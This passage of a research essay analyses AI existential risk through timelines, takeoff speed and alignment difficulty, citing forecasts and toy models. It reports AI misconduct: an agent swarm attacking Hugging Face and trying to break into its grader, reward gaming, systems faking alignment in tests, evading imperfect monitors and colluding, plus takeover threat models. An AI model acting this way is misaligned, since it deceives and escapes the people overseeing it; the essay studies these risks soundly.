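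The 50% figure is a compromise. McAleese thought the risk might be 90% or higher if nobody had done any alignment work, while Toby Ord estimated 10% for this century, assuming a serious effort. McAleese wanted only the right order of magnitude, which is enough to compare AI with other dangers.

That comparison is necessary because an aligned superintelligence could protect people from other catastrophes, so delaying it would leave them exposed for longer. McAleese uses Ord's estimates of these dangers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between *state risks* and *step risks*. State risks, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, build up the longer humanity is exposed to them. Step risks come with a particular event, such as the invention of a dangerous technology. State risks add only about 0.003 percentage points a year, around 1/300 of the risk that a year of alignment research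 removes. The step risks from technologies other than AI, including engineered pandemics, come to about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI.

Whether delaying AI is harmful depends on how much these step risks and the risk from AI each change in a year, not on their total sizes. McAleese's rule for when to speed AI up implies this, although McAleese concluded that delay could be harmful if the step risks are larger than the risk from AI, or growing. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is only 0.08 percentage points a year, so waiting still looks much better than hurrying. The exception is a danger that people can see coming. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If all of that risk arrived in one known year, delaying AI past that year would add as much risk as three years of alignment research would remove.

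Delay also becomes less valuable if researchers solve the easier problems first, which McAleese thought possible. If each year of research removes 2% of the *remaining* risk, the first year still removes one point. After 50 years, the risk is 18% instead of the original model's zero, and another year removes less than 0.4 points. That is still more than four times the 0.08 points from other technologies. The conclusion depends much less on the order in which problems are solved than on the first, unmeasured guess that a year of research removes about one point.

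### Few developers and familiar methods

AI that comes early could be safer in some respects. McAleese notes that when powerful AI is expensive, only large, well-funded developers can build it. These developers can afford safety teams, and regulators can find the developers. Later, cheaper hardware could let many more groups build it, some with no money for safety. Researchers who expect AI to come soon can also be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system.

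A handful of companies might build AI in 2028 with methods close to today's, or dozens of groups might build it in 2050 with a method invented in 2048. In the second case, researchers would have had 22 more years, but much of their work may not apply to the new method. With so many groups, it is also more likely that one deploys a system the others would have held back. The later date could therefore make both misalignment and deployment more likely, even if institutions had become better at correcting failures.

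The first half of this comparison was more accurate in 2022 than it is in 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, already writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the leading American ones. So early AI would not come from one or two cautious laboratories, though it would still have far fewer developers than if anyone could build it on a personal computer.

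### Research that has to wait for advanced AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the value of extra time depends on when people get it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. Studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

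If he is right, the number of years until dangerous AI is a poor measure of how much useful research people can do. Suppose dangerous AI arrives in 2031 in one future, after researchers have had five years to study capable agents. In another, it arrives in 2045, but the first capable agents appear only in 2044. The second future has a much longer timeline but may still have a smaller amount of useful safety research.

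Amodei's company profits from building AI, and he calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, so it suits him if a slowdown of a year or two is enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI systems help with the research. At McAleese's rate, two years would reduce the risk by two percentage points. Amodei must believe that research on current models reduces the risk many times faster than that. He may be right, since McAleese's rate is an average over 50 years and includes work on much weaker systems.

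Amodei proposed slowing AI development by having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop its successors. According to Lifland's modelling, this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait. If it kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

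### Forecasts in late 2026

The latest change in timelines followed a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR's main result was that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

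Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, drew the most dramatic conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Two interviews later in November show the range of opinion among people who take the possibility seriously. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is with the head of the Alignment Research Center, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is with Kokotajlo and a more sceptical researcher, Ege Erdil. Surveys of the wider field give later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for the research organisation RAND.

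| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
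| Kokotajlo, interviewed by Patel | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Survey of AI researchers from 2023, cited by Sarma and colleagues | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, because that also requires the economy to adopt the machines. The forecasts of Lifland and colleagues and of Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

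These forecasts change quickly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts hardly moved in August, when even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's report three months later. A forecaster should therefore still treat short timelines as uncertain, and so as a driver that can make the steps correlated.

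### The assumptions of 2021

In the exchange with Carlsmith, 2035 counted as an early arrival date. Five years later Erdil, the sceptic in the debate with Kokotajlo, has a median of 2040. Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. Carlsmith's 65% probability of arrival by 2070 now looks much too low, while Kokotajlo's 60% by 2035 looks reasonable and perhaps cautious.

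Events have supported Carlsmith's view on warning shots. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to break into the system that graded them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei gives the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and he mentions similar, less severe incidents at other companies. Short timelines have therefore not ruled out warnings, but they may still leave people little time to act on them. Amodei worries that a swarm with the same motives could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

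Christiano now also thinks there is a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. His condition differs from Kokotajlo's because it concerns how developers behave as well as when AI arrives. Part of the risk Kokotajlo attributed to an early date may therefore come from haste.

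Kokotajlo and McAleese both measured alignment research in years, which made sense while people did nearly all of it. If AI now doubles the pace of capability research but leaves safety research at its old speed, each advance in capability comes with half as much safety work as before. If AI speeds up both equally, a short timeline does much less harm. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, so he describes the hope that AI systems will work out how to align their successors during the intelligence explosion. People would then have to judge the proposed solutions in whatever time was left, with help from systems that might be misaligned.

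## Fast takeoff

Once AI systems do most AI research, the time people have left to respond depends on the speed of *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, while a slow one lasts years or decades. A fast takeoff could make misalignment more likely because safety methods would fall behind the systems. It could also make people less likely to correct problems, because one project could gain an overwhelming lead and people would have fewer chances to fix what goes wrong.

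### What counts as takeoff

Writers measure the length of a takeoff between different points. Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called a takeoff fast only if it took minutes, hours or days. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of weeks or less. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures from an earlier point, when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can automate all of them. Davidson's median estimate for this period was three years, and he expected superintelligence less than a year after AI matched human professionals at every cognitive task. A takeoff can therefore take years by Davidson's measure even if going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes only months.

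The speed of takeoff is separate from its date. A slow takeoff could begin next year and a fast one in 2060, although speed and date may be correlated.

A fast takeoff can also happen without a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. If progress is continuous, people will see slightly weaker systems before the dangerous ones, but in a fast takeoff they might have only a few weeks to study those weaker systems.

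Takeoff also does not have to show up in the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish what AI can do from its deployment and from the transformation of society. Davidson considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, for example by how many years annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. This would be easy to measure, but AI could improve explosively while other bottlenecks held the economy back. A company could have a superintelligence in its data centre while most office workers were still learning to use much weaker systems.

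### The research feedback loop

Better AI can do AI research faster, which produces still better AI. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Eth and Davidson (2025) use a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to show when each effect is stronger.

The model has a fixed number of chips, which at first can run only one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the model, and one and a half times as many in the other. The table continues both patterns to a fourth doubling.

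| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (×3) | Months | Papers needed (×1.5) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

In the first version, the work triples while the workforce only doubles, so progress fades. In the second, the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before. The times add up to 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, at which point the model gives infinite efficiency. Real software would reach physical limits first, but it might improve enormously before then.

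Eth and Davidson summarise the balance in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, and twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. So:

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is 1, they stay the same length. If r is below 1, they get longer and progress slows.

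Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in ten months. Whether this counts as a fast takeoff depends on r, how quickly the loop starts and how far AI has to go.

A fast takeoff could start quickly, because training a frontier system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips used for training could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years many millions. They roughly estimate that full automation of AI research might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. The first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, but efficiency improvements would soon reduce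 that number.

To estimate r, they compared the past rate of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that r is probably above 1. This evidence is indirect, and researchers' computing power also grew quickly in those years, so some of the progress credited to the researchers may have come from the extra experiments this allowed.

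The main sceptical argument is that a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips can run only a limited number of experiments, and that training each new generation of models can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs need less computing power, so these limits loosen as software improves. The reply is persuasive if small experiments can show what will work in large models. If researchers have to test their ideas at close to full scale, the fixed supply of chips will slow them much more.

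### Forecasts of the speed

In 2023, Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He guessed that this would require about 10,000 times as much *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). In a simple calculation with human effort alone, effective compute grew about threefold a year, so the increase would take eight years. A fuller model in which AI helps with the research gave five years, and allowing for uncertainty about the inputs lowered the median to three, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years.

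The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project adds *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI has automated coding, a company can write experiments faster than its chips can run them. Faster coding then helps less and less, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. With the group's median settings, improvements in taste alone are not enough to accelerate research, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations.

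Companies will also keep buying chips, so takeoff could be fast even without that acceleration. Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three years. His estimates were higher than the model's, partly because AI might also automate chip design and production.

The AI Futures Project's next major revision, in 2026, gave very fast takeoffs a lower probability. The group had previously assumed that software improvements take effect as soon as researchers find them, but companies have to train a new system first. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which on its own makes very fast takeoffs more probable.

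METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's model because changing one uncertain parameter could move its forecast for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter mainly affects when takeoff starts. METR's simpler model does not forecast takeoff, because it treats coding and research taste as a single skill. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Project's model less on takeoff speed than on timelines.

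### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic's employees have reported that AI gives them a large and growing speed-up in coding. In one survey, the median estimate was 1.25 times for a model released in September 2025, while the average in an April 2026 survey was 4 times. Kokotajlo thought employees were probably exaggerating and estimated a speed-up of about 2 times. A METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

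Faster coding does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount. The AI Futures Project cites a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI speeds up AI research labour as a whole by about 1.7 times. Research progress would speed up by less if experiments are the bottleneck.

AI's research taste may be improving too. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, the model Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks that test this skill. But people can check the answers to these tasks, and much of a researcher's judgement goes into choices that are harder to check.

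The group also compared events with its scenario *AI 2027* and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. The speed-up that AI gives to research was much further behind the scenario than the other measures, partly because the group now thinks the speed-up was smaller at the start than it had estimated.

These figures all come from a time when people still did part of the research, so they are only limited evidence about r, which describes what would happen after full automation.

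### Safety knowledge that falls behind

Developers test safety methods on the systems they have and then use them on the next ones. The methods are more likely to keep working when each system differs little from its predecessor. In a fast takeoff, a method that takes six months to develop might be ready only after several generations of AI have been replaced.

The economist Li Gan has built a model that separates this effect from the others. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human experts in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the amount used for research doubles the pace of progress. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The danger in any month is:

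[h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × e^(−S)

Here F is capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having systems of that capability in use. The second is the danger of training stronger systems whose properties nobody knows yet. A year of safety research at the normal rate reduces both dangers to about 36% of what they would have been.

Gan's main scenario has an 18-month takeoff and a 75% probability of catastrophe. Both figures are inputs to the model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is. But the equations show how speed matters. The next table compares this scenario with two variations in which every stage of takeoff takes a third as long.

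| Length of takeoff | Safety knowledge gained per month | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Normal | 75% |
| 6 months | Normal | About 90% |
| 6 months | Three times normal | About 60% |

In the second row, people know less about safety when each new level of capability arrives. In the third, they know as much as in the 18-month scenario and spend less time exposed to dangerous systems. That advantage relies on the model's assumption that the danger stops when takeoff ends, which may be far too optimistic.

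### A decisive lead

A misaligned system can disempower humanity only if it can overcome all opposition, including from other AI systems. In a slow takeoff, a project a few months behind the leader has systems that are nearly as good, but in a fast takeoff the same gap could give the leader a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

Progress speeds up in Gan's scenario: the first half of the capability scale takes 15 months and the second half takes three. A rival exactly six months behind the leader on this path would trail by 0.10 on the scale at month 6, but by 0.71 at month 18, when the leader has reached the top and the rival is still at 0.29. Copying would narrow the gap, and Gan assumes that ideas leaking from the leader to the rival close about a tenth of it each month.

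A lead also depends on what drives the takeoff. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, think an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country. If progress also depended on better chips and the industries that produce them, they think many countries and companies would share power.

A decisive lead could make people safer if the leader's systems were aligned, because the leader could then stop others from using dangerous ones. Gan's results depend heavily on whether this happens. If two rival countries pause for two years while continuing safety research, the probability of catastrophe is 7% when the first to finish takeoff ends the danger from both, and 79% when the other country carries on. But a decisive lead also makes the alignment of the leader's own systems more important, because if they are misaligned,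 nobody else may be strong enough to stop them.

Even a superintelligence with a large lead might need time to gain power over the physical world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks a fast catastrophe into six conditions, where "quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks:

- T1: A superintelligent agent exists.
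- T2: It already has the knowledge it needs (T2a), or it does not (T2b).
- T3: If it does not, it acquires the knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- T4: It turns knowledge into control over critical systems quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- T5: With enough knowledge and control, it is able to cause a catastrophe.
- T6: It misuses this ability quickly (T6a), eventually or never.

A fast catastrophe follows if T1, T4a, T5 and T6a all hold and the agent already has the knowledge or acquires it quickly. Luuk mainly doubts T3a, because new weapons or manufacturing methods need physical experiments, and even a clever experimenter has to wait for the results. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

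Luuk illustrates this with a simulation in which intelligence is the probability, β, that an agent picks the best available hypothesis to test rather than a random one. If a fraction p of the hypotheses are useful, each pick is useful with probability β + (1 − β)p. Each test takes all agents equally long, so an agent with β = 0.9 can make discoveries at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. When Luuk made the tests 100 times slower, to represent physical experiments, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis took about 95 times as long to finish.

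The ceiling of nine follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. In the simulation, a superintelligence cannot design a faster experiment or learn more from the same data. Luuk also accepts that the argument is weaker for purely digital routes to power, where an agent can test ideas at the speed of a computer. AI research is largely digital too, so the need for physical experiments limits what a superintelligence could do at first more than it delays its arrival. If those experiments took six months, they would rule out a catastrophe within days but could still leave people very little time.

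Two of Luuk's conditions, T3a and T4a, become more likely together if the route to power is digital, because the agent can then probably both learn what it needs and seize control quickly. Luuk therefore recommends adding physical checks to digital systems, such as keys or approval by several people. In the digital simulation, authorisation delays reduced the advantage of the agent with β = 0.9 over the one with β = 0.1 from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

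### Rounds of correction

Suppose people need four months to notice a problem, develop a fix and put it into use, and each attempt has a 30% chance of success. A two-year takeoff gives them time for six attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the problem remains unfixed is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. A four-month takeoff gives them time for only one attempt, which raises that chance to 70%.

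In practice the rounds are not independent. The same people use similar tools each time, and the problem may be one that none of their repairs can fix. Suppose that half of all problems have a 55% chance of being fixed in each round and the other half have only a 5% chance. The average for the first round is still 30%, so the four-month takeoff still leaves 70% of problems unfixed. But the two-year takeoff now leaves 37% unfixed instead of 12%, because nearly all the problems that remain after the early rounds are from the harder half.

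People can also learn from failures. If the chance of success started at 30% and rose by ten percentage points after each failed round, six rounds would leave only 0.5% of problems unfixed. Slow takeoff is most valuable when people learn from their failures rather than repeat the same attempt.

The length of a takeoff can make it seem that people would have time for more useful rounds of repairs than they would. Gan's 18-month takeoff has time for four rounds, but three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. That is too short for even one full round of repairs on the most capable systems, unless AI also speeds up the repairs.

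We can also use these numbers to estimate how strongly takeoff speed could link misalignment with missed correction. Suppose that takeoff is equally likely to last four months or two years, and that the probability of a missed correction is 70% in the first case and 12% in the second, as in the independent case. If misalignment has a probability of 60% with the fast takeoff and 40% with the slow one, both steps happen with probability 23%, compared with 20% from multiplying their overall probabilities. The correlation is modest because takeoff speed has only a small effect on misalignment in this example. The real size of that effect depends mostly on whether safety research can speed up as much as the rest of AI research.

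## Intrinsic alignment difficulty

More rounds of repair help only if people can work out how to align the system. The third driver, intrinsic alignment difficulty, is how hard this is, regardless of how much effort people make. Greater difficulty makes misalignment more likely. It could make deployment more or less likely, depending on whether people can see that a system is misaligned.

### Difficulty and effort

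AI systems come out misaligned if solving alignment takes more useful work than people do before AI becomes dangerous. Short timelines and careless companies reduce the amount of work done, while intrinsic difficulty is the amount needed. Carlsmith thought this difficulty was fairly independent of timelines. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that if AI safety mainly needs good operations and people who care, Anthropic could probably provide them, but if the problems go well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone".

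W depends on the methods available, which is why Carlsmith calls the problem a moving target. Developers once wrote objectives by hand and now mostly shape them through training. One day they might edit a network directly, or give it instructions in plain English that it adopts as its own goals. A problem that is very hard with today's methods could be easy with those future methods.

W also depends on what counts as success. Carlsmith calls a system *fully* aligned with respect to power if it would not seek power in unintended ways in any physically possible situation, and *practically* aligned if it does not do so in the situations it actually encounters. Practical alignment is enough to prevent a catastrophe, and developers can reach it by making the system's goals safe in some range of situations and then keeping the system within that range. But Carlsmith thinks a system that would seize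 power from its makers in even one possible situation is at least a red flag about the project.

### Proxies for what people want

Developers cannot give an AI system their goals directly, so they use a *proxy*, something that usually correlates with what they want. Carlsmith's examples include hand-written objectives, clicks, profits, human ratings and English sentences. Any of these can leave out information that the system needs to behave well in every situation.

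Researchers have many small examples of AI systems learning to score well in ways their designers did not intend. An AI that earned points for hitting green blocks along the route of a boat race learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another, trained on people's ratings of its attempts to grasp an object, learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Such faults are usually easy to fix in weak systems. They become harder to anticipate as AI gets better at finding solutions that people would not think of, and that ability is a large part of what makes AI useful.

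Human ratings work well as long as the raters understand what they are rating. Once a system's work is too complicated for them, or the system can mislead them, it can get high ratings for behaviour they would reject if they understood it. Carlsmith thinks human feedback may still be enough. But it would have to work without unrealistic amounts of human labour, cover behaviour whose consequences nobody has seen yet, give the system no reason to manipulate its raters, and remain effective as AI becomes more capable.

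A more intelligent system will probably understand better what people mean, but this does not solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines training sophisticated agents to get bananas in an environment where they need to understand people. They might learn exactly what people mean by aligned behaviour, and behave that way whenever it got them bananas, while still caring only about bananas.

### Selection without control over goals

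Training a system on a perfect measure of good behaviour might still not give it the right goals. Most machine learning selects systems that score well, without directly controlling why they do. If every maze in training has a green arrow at its exit, a system whose goal is to reach the exit and one whose goal is to reach green arrows will both get full marks, and they will behave differently only in mazes where the arrow is somewhere else.

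Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it gave them desires for things like sex and status, which they can now pursue while using birth control. Carlsmith also mentions a simulation in which agents evolved to hide from predators in trees. They became so attached to the trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave.

He gives three reasons to expect a system to learn the wrong goals. A proxy may be simpler to learn than the real objective. It may also give quicker feedback, as curiosity does in a video game where the real reward comes only after a long series of correct moves. Finally, doing well in training leads to deployment and more influence, so a system that understands its situation would have a reason to do well whichever of many goals it had, and comparatively few of those goals are intended.

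The third reason is the most worrying for deployment, because such a system would look just like an aligned one, but it is also the most speculative. Carlsmith accepts that the best performers might be systems that really want what the training measures, and he calls the frequency of these failures an open empirical question. Researchers are starting to measure some of the relevant pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for estimating which features of training make a given trait more common.

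Developers could also aim for goals that give less reason to seek power, such as short-term ones. A system whose goals concern only the next hour gains little from a plan that takes a year to work. But companies will want AI to run factories and manage long experiments. Developers also select systems by their behaviour, which makes it hard to be sure that a system's goals are short-term.

### How the causes of failure can hide it

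Developers often use the same kind of human judgement to train a system and to test it. If reviewers could recognise 90 out of 100 possible flaws, and training removed every flaw they recognised, the same reviewers would find nothing wrong when they tested the system, although ten flaws would remain. Reviewers with the same overall skill but unrelated blind spots would find about nine of the ten. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that the system has no flaws, unless the testers can recognise flaws that the trainers could not.

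A capable misaligned system also has a reason to behave well in tests. Earlier sections treated this deception as a direct link from misalignment to deployment. The difficulty of alignment is also a common cause of both steps, because the conditions that let bad goals survive training make those goals hard to find afterwards.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives when a system earns rewards for completing tasks and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule brings an extra reward g, the monitor catches a fraction d of violations, and the penalty is c, then breaking the rule pays whenever:

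g > d × c

Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 for breaking a rule and a penalty of 10 if a monitor catches it. Breaking the rule then has a higher expected payoff than obeying it whenever the monitor catches less than 10% of violations. Doubling the penalty lowers the threshold to 5%, but it also doubles the loss the system avoids each time it escapes detection. The system can avoid the penalty either by obeying the rule, which means giving up the reward, or by evading the monitor, which lets it keep the reward.

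Baum concludes that more training can make a system less safe by improving its ability to evade the monitor. Extra alignment training may not be enough if the system learns to follow the rules only in situations that resemble that training. This analysis shows which strategies the rewards favour, but not how often training will find them.

### Two worlds in which alignment is equally hard

In two hypothetical worlds, 60% of powerful systems are misaligned, aligned systems always pass their tests, and developers deploy every system that passes. In the first world, misaligned systems fail blatantly. They ignore instructions, break things and are mostly useless, so only 10% of them pass. In the second, they fail silently, and 90% of them pass.

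In the blatant world, developers deploy 46% of all systems, and 6% of all systems are both misaligned and deployed. In the silent world, developers deploy 94% of all systems, and 54% are both misaligned and deployed. That second share is nine times as high as in the blatant world, although alignment is equally hard in both.

If failures were just as blatant but only 10% of systems were misaligned, developers would deploy 91% of systems. So when failures are blatant, greater alignment difficulty makes deployment much less likely. It still raises the share of systems that are both misaligned and deployed from 1% to 6%, but a forecaster who assumed that developers deploy hard-to-align systems as readily as easy ones would expect a much larger increase.

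The correlation between the steps depends on whether failures become more or less visible as alignment gets harder. If the easy and hard worlds are equally likely, the overall probability of misalignment is 35%. In each row of the next table, a misaligned system has a 50% chance of passing its tests, averaged across the two worlds. Treating the steps as independent would therefore give the same 17.5% probability in every row that a system is misaligned and passes its tests.

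| If alignment is harder, failures are | Misaligned and deployed, easy world | Misaligned and deployed, hard world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More silent (10% pass in the easy world, 90% in the hard one) | 1% | 54% | 27.5% |
| Equally visible (50% pass in both) | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| More blatant (90% pass in the easy world, 10% in the hard one) | 9% | 6% | 7.5% |

In the last row, people are safer if alignment is hard, because they notice the difficulty. Difficulty has a similarly mixed effect on the other two steps. If AI agents are useless until somebody aligns them, companies have weaker incentives to build them. Hard alignment also makes a misaligned system hard to repair after deployment, but people can switch off a system that fails blatantly, as long as it cannot stop them.

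Carlsmith's third premise already partly accounts for how visible misalignment is, because it requires misaligned systems to look attractive to deploy. If every misaligned system were obviously useless, the premise would be false however hard alignment was. His 40% is therefore an estimate of difficulty and concealment together. Someone who treated it as an estimate of difficulty alone, then lowered it to account for visible failures, would count those failures twice.

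### Misaligned systems that are still useful

Obvious failures protect people only if they also make a system not worth using. Carlsmith lists "bottlenecks on usefulness" among the factors that affect deployment, along with competition, the number of developers and deception. Alignment is a bottleneck when a system cannot do its job without it. For example, a household robot that ignores its owner's instructions is of little use, so its maker has to fix that problem before selling it.

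But a system can do its job on almost every day of the year and still be misaligned. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in particular kinds of storm, sends power to only one of them. Its operators would find it very useful until the first such storm. This system does not seek power, but one that sought power only when it had a real chance of success would look just as useful until that chance came. Market pressure removes failures that show up in ordinary use, which may not include the most dangerous ones.

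Fixing flaws also changes the mix of visible and hidden ones. If half of a system's flaws are visible, and developers fix 90% of those but none of the hidden ones, the hidden share of the remaining flaws rises from 50% to 91%. The system is safer because it has fewer flaws, but it is also more attractive to deploy. A world where most failures are blatant can gradually become one where most are silent, without anyone intending to hide anything.

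People may also deploy systems despite blatant failures, either by accident, as Carlsmith and Soares both mention in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, or knowingly. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was about as visible as a failure could be, and developers have kept releasing stronger models. Today's agents sometimes cheat but are clearly useful enough to sell. The 10% pass rate in the blatant world is therefore probably too optimistic for any failure that doesn't ruin the product.

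### Alignment methods with the same weaknesses

If one alignment method fails silently, another might still catch the problem, provided that it has different weaknesses. Dung and Mai examined seven methods:

- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- *AI feedback*: another AI does the rating, following principles that people have written.
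- *Weak-to-strong generalisation*: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may end up performing better than its supervisor.
- *Debate*: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person picks the winner.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system then learns from the combined result.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
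- *Scientist AI*: developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

For each method, they asked whether it might fail under seven conditions.

| Condition | Methods that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot pay the extra cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
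| Systems start pretending to be aligned early in their development | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in many areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
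| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Dung and Mai's discussion also counts deception and collusion against iterated amplification, although their summary table does not.

The three cheapest methods are human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. Even if a developer combined them, all three might fail under any of five conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one such condition, the last in the table, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art system. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses but are also the most expensive, so a company that fears falling behind is unlikely to choose them.

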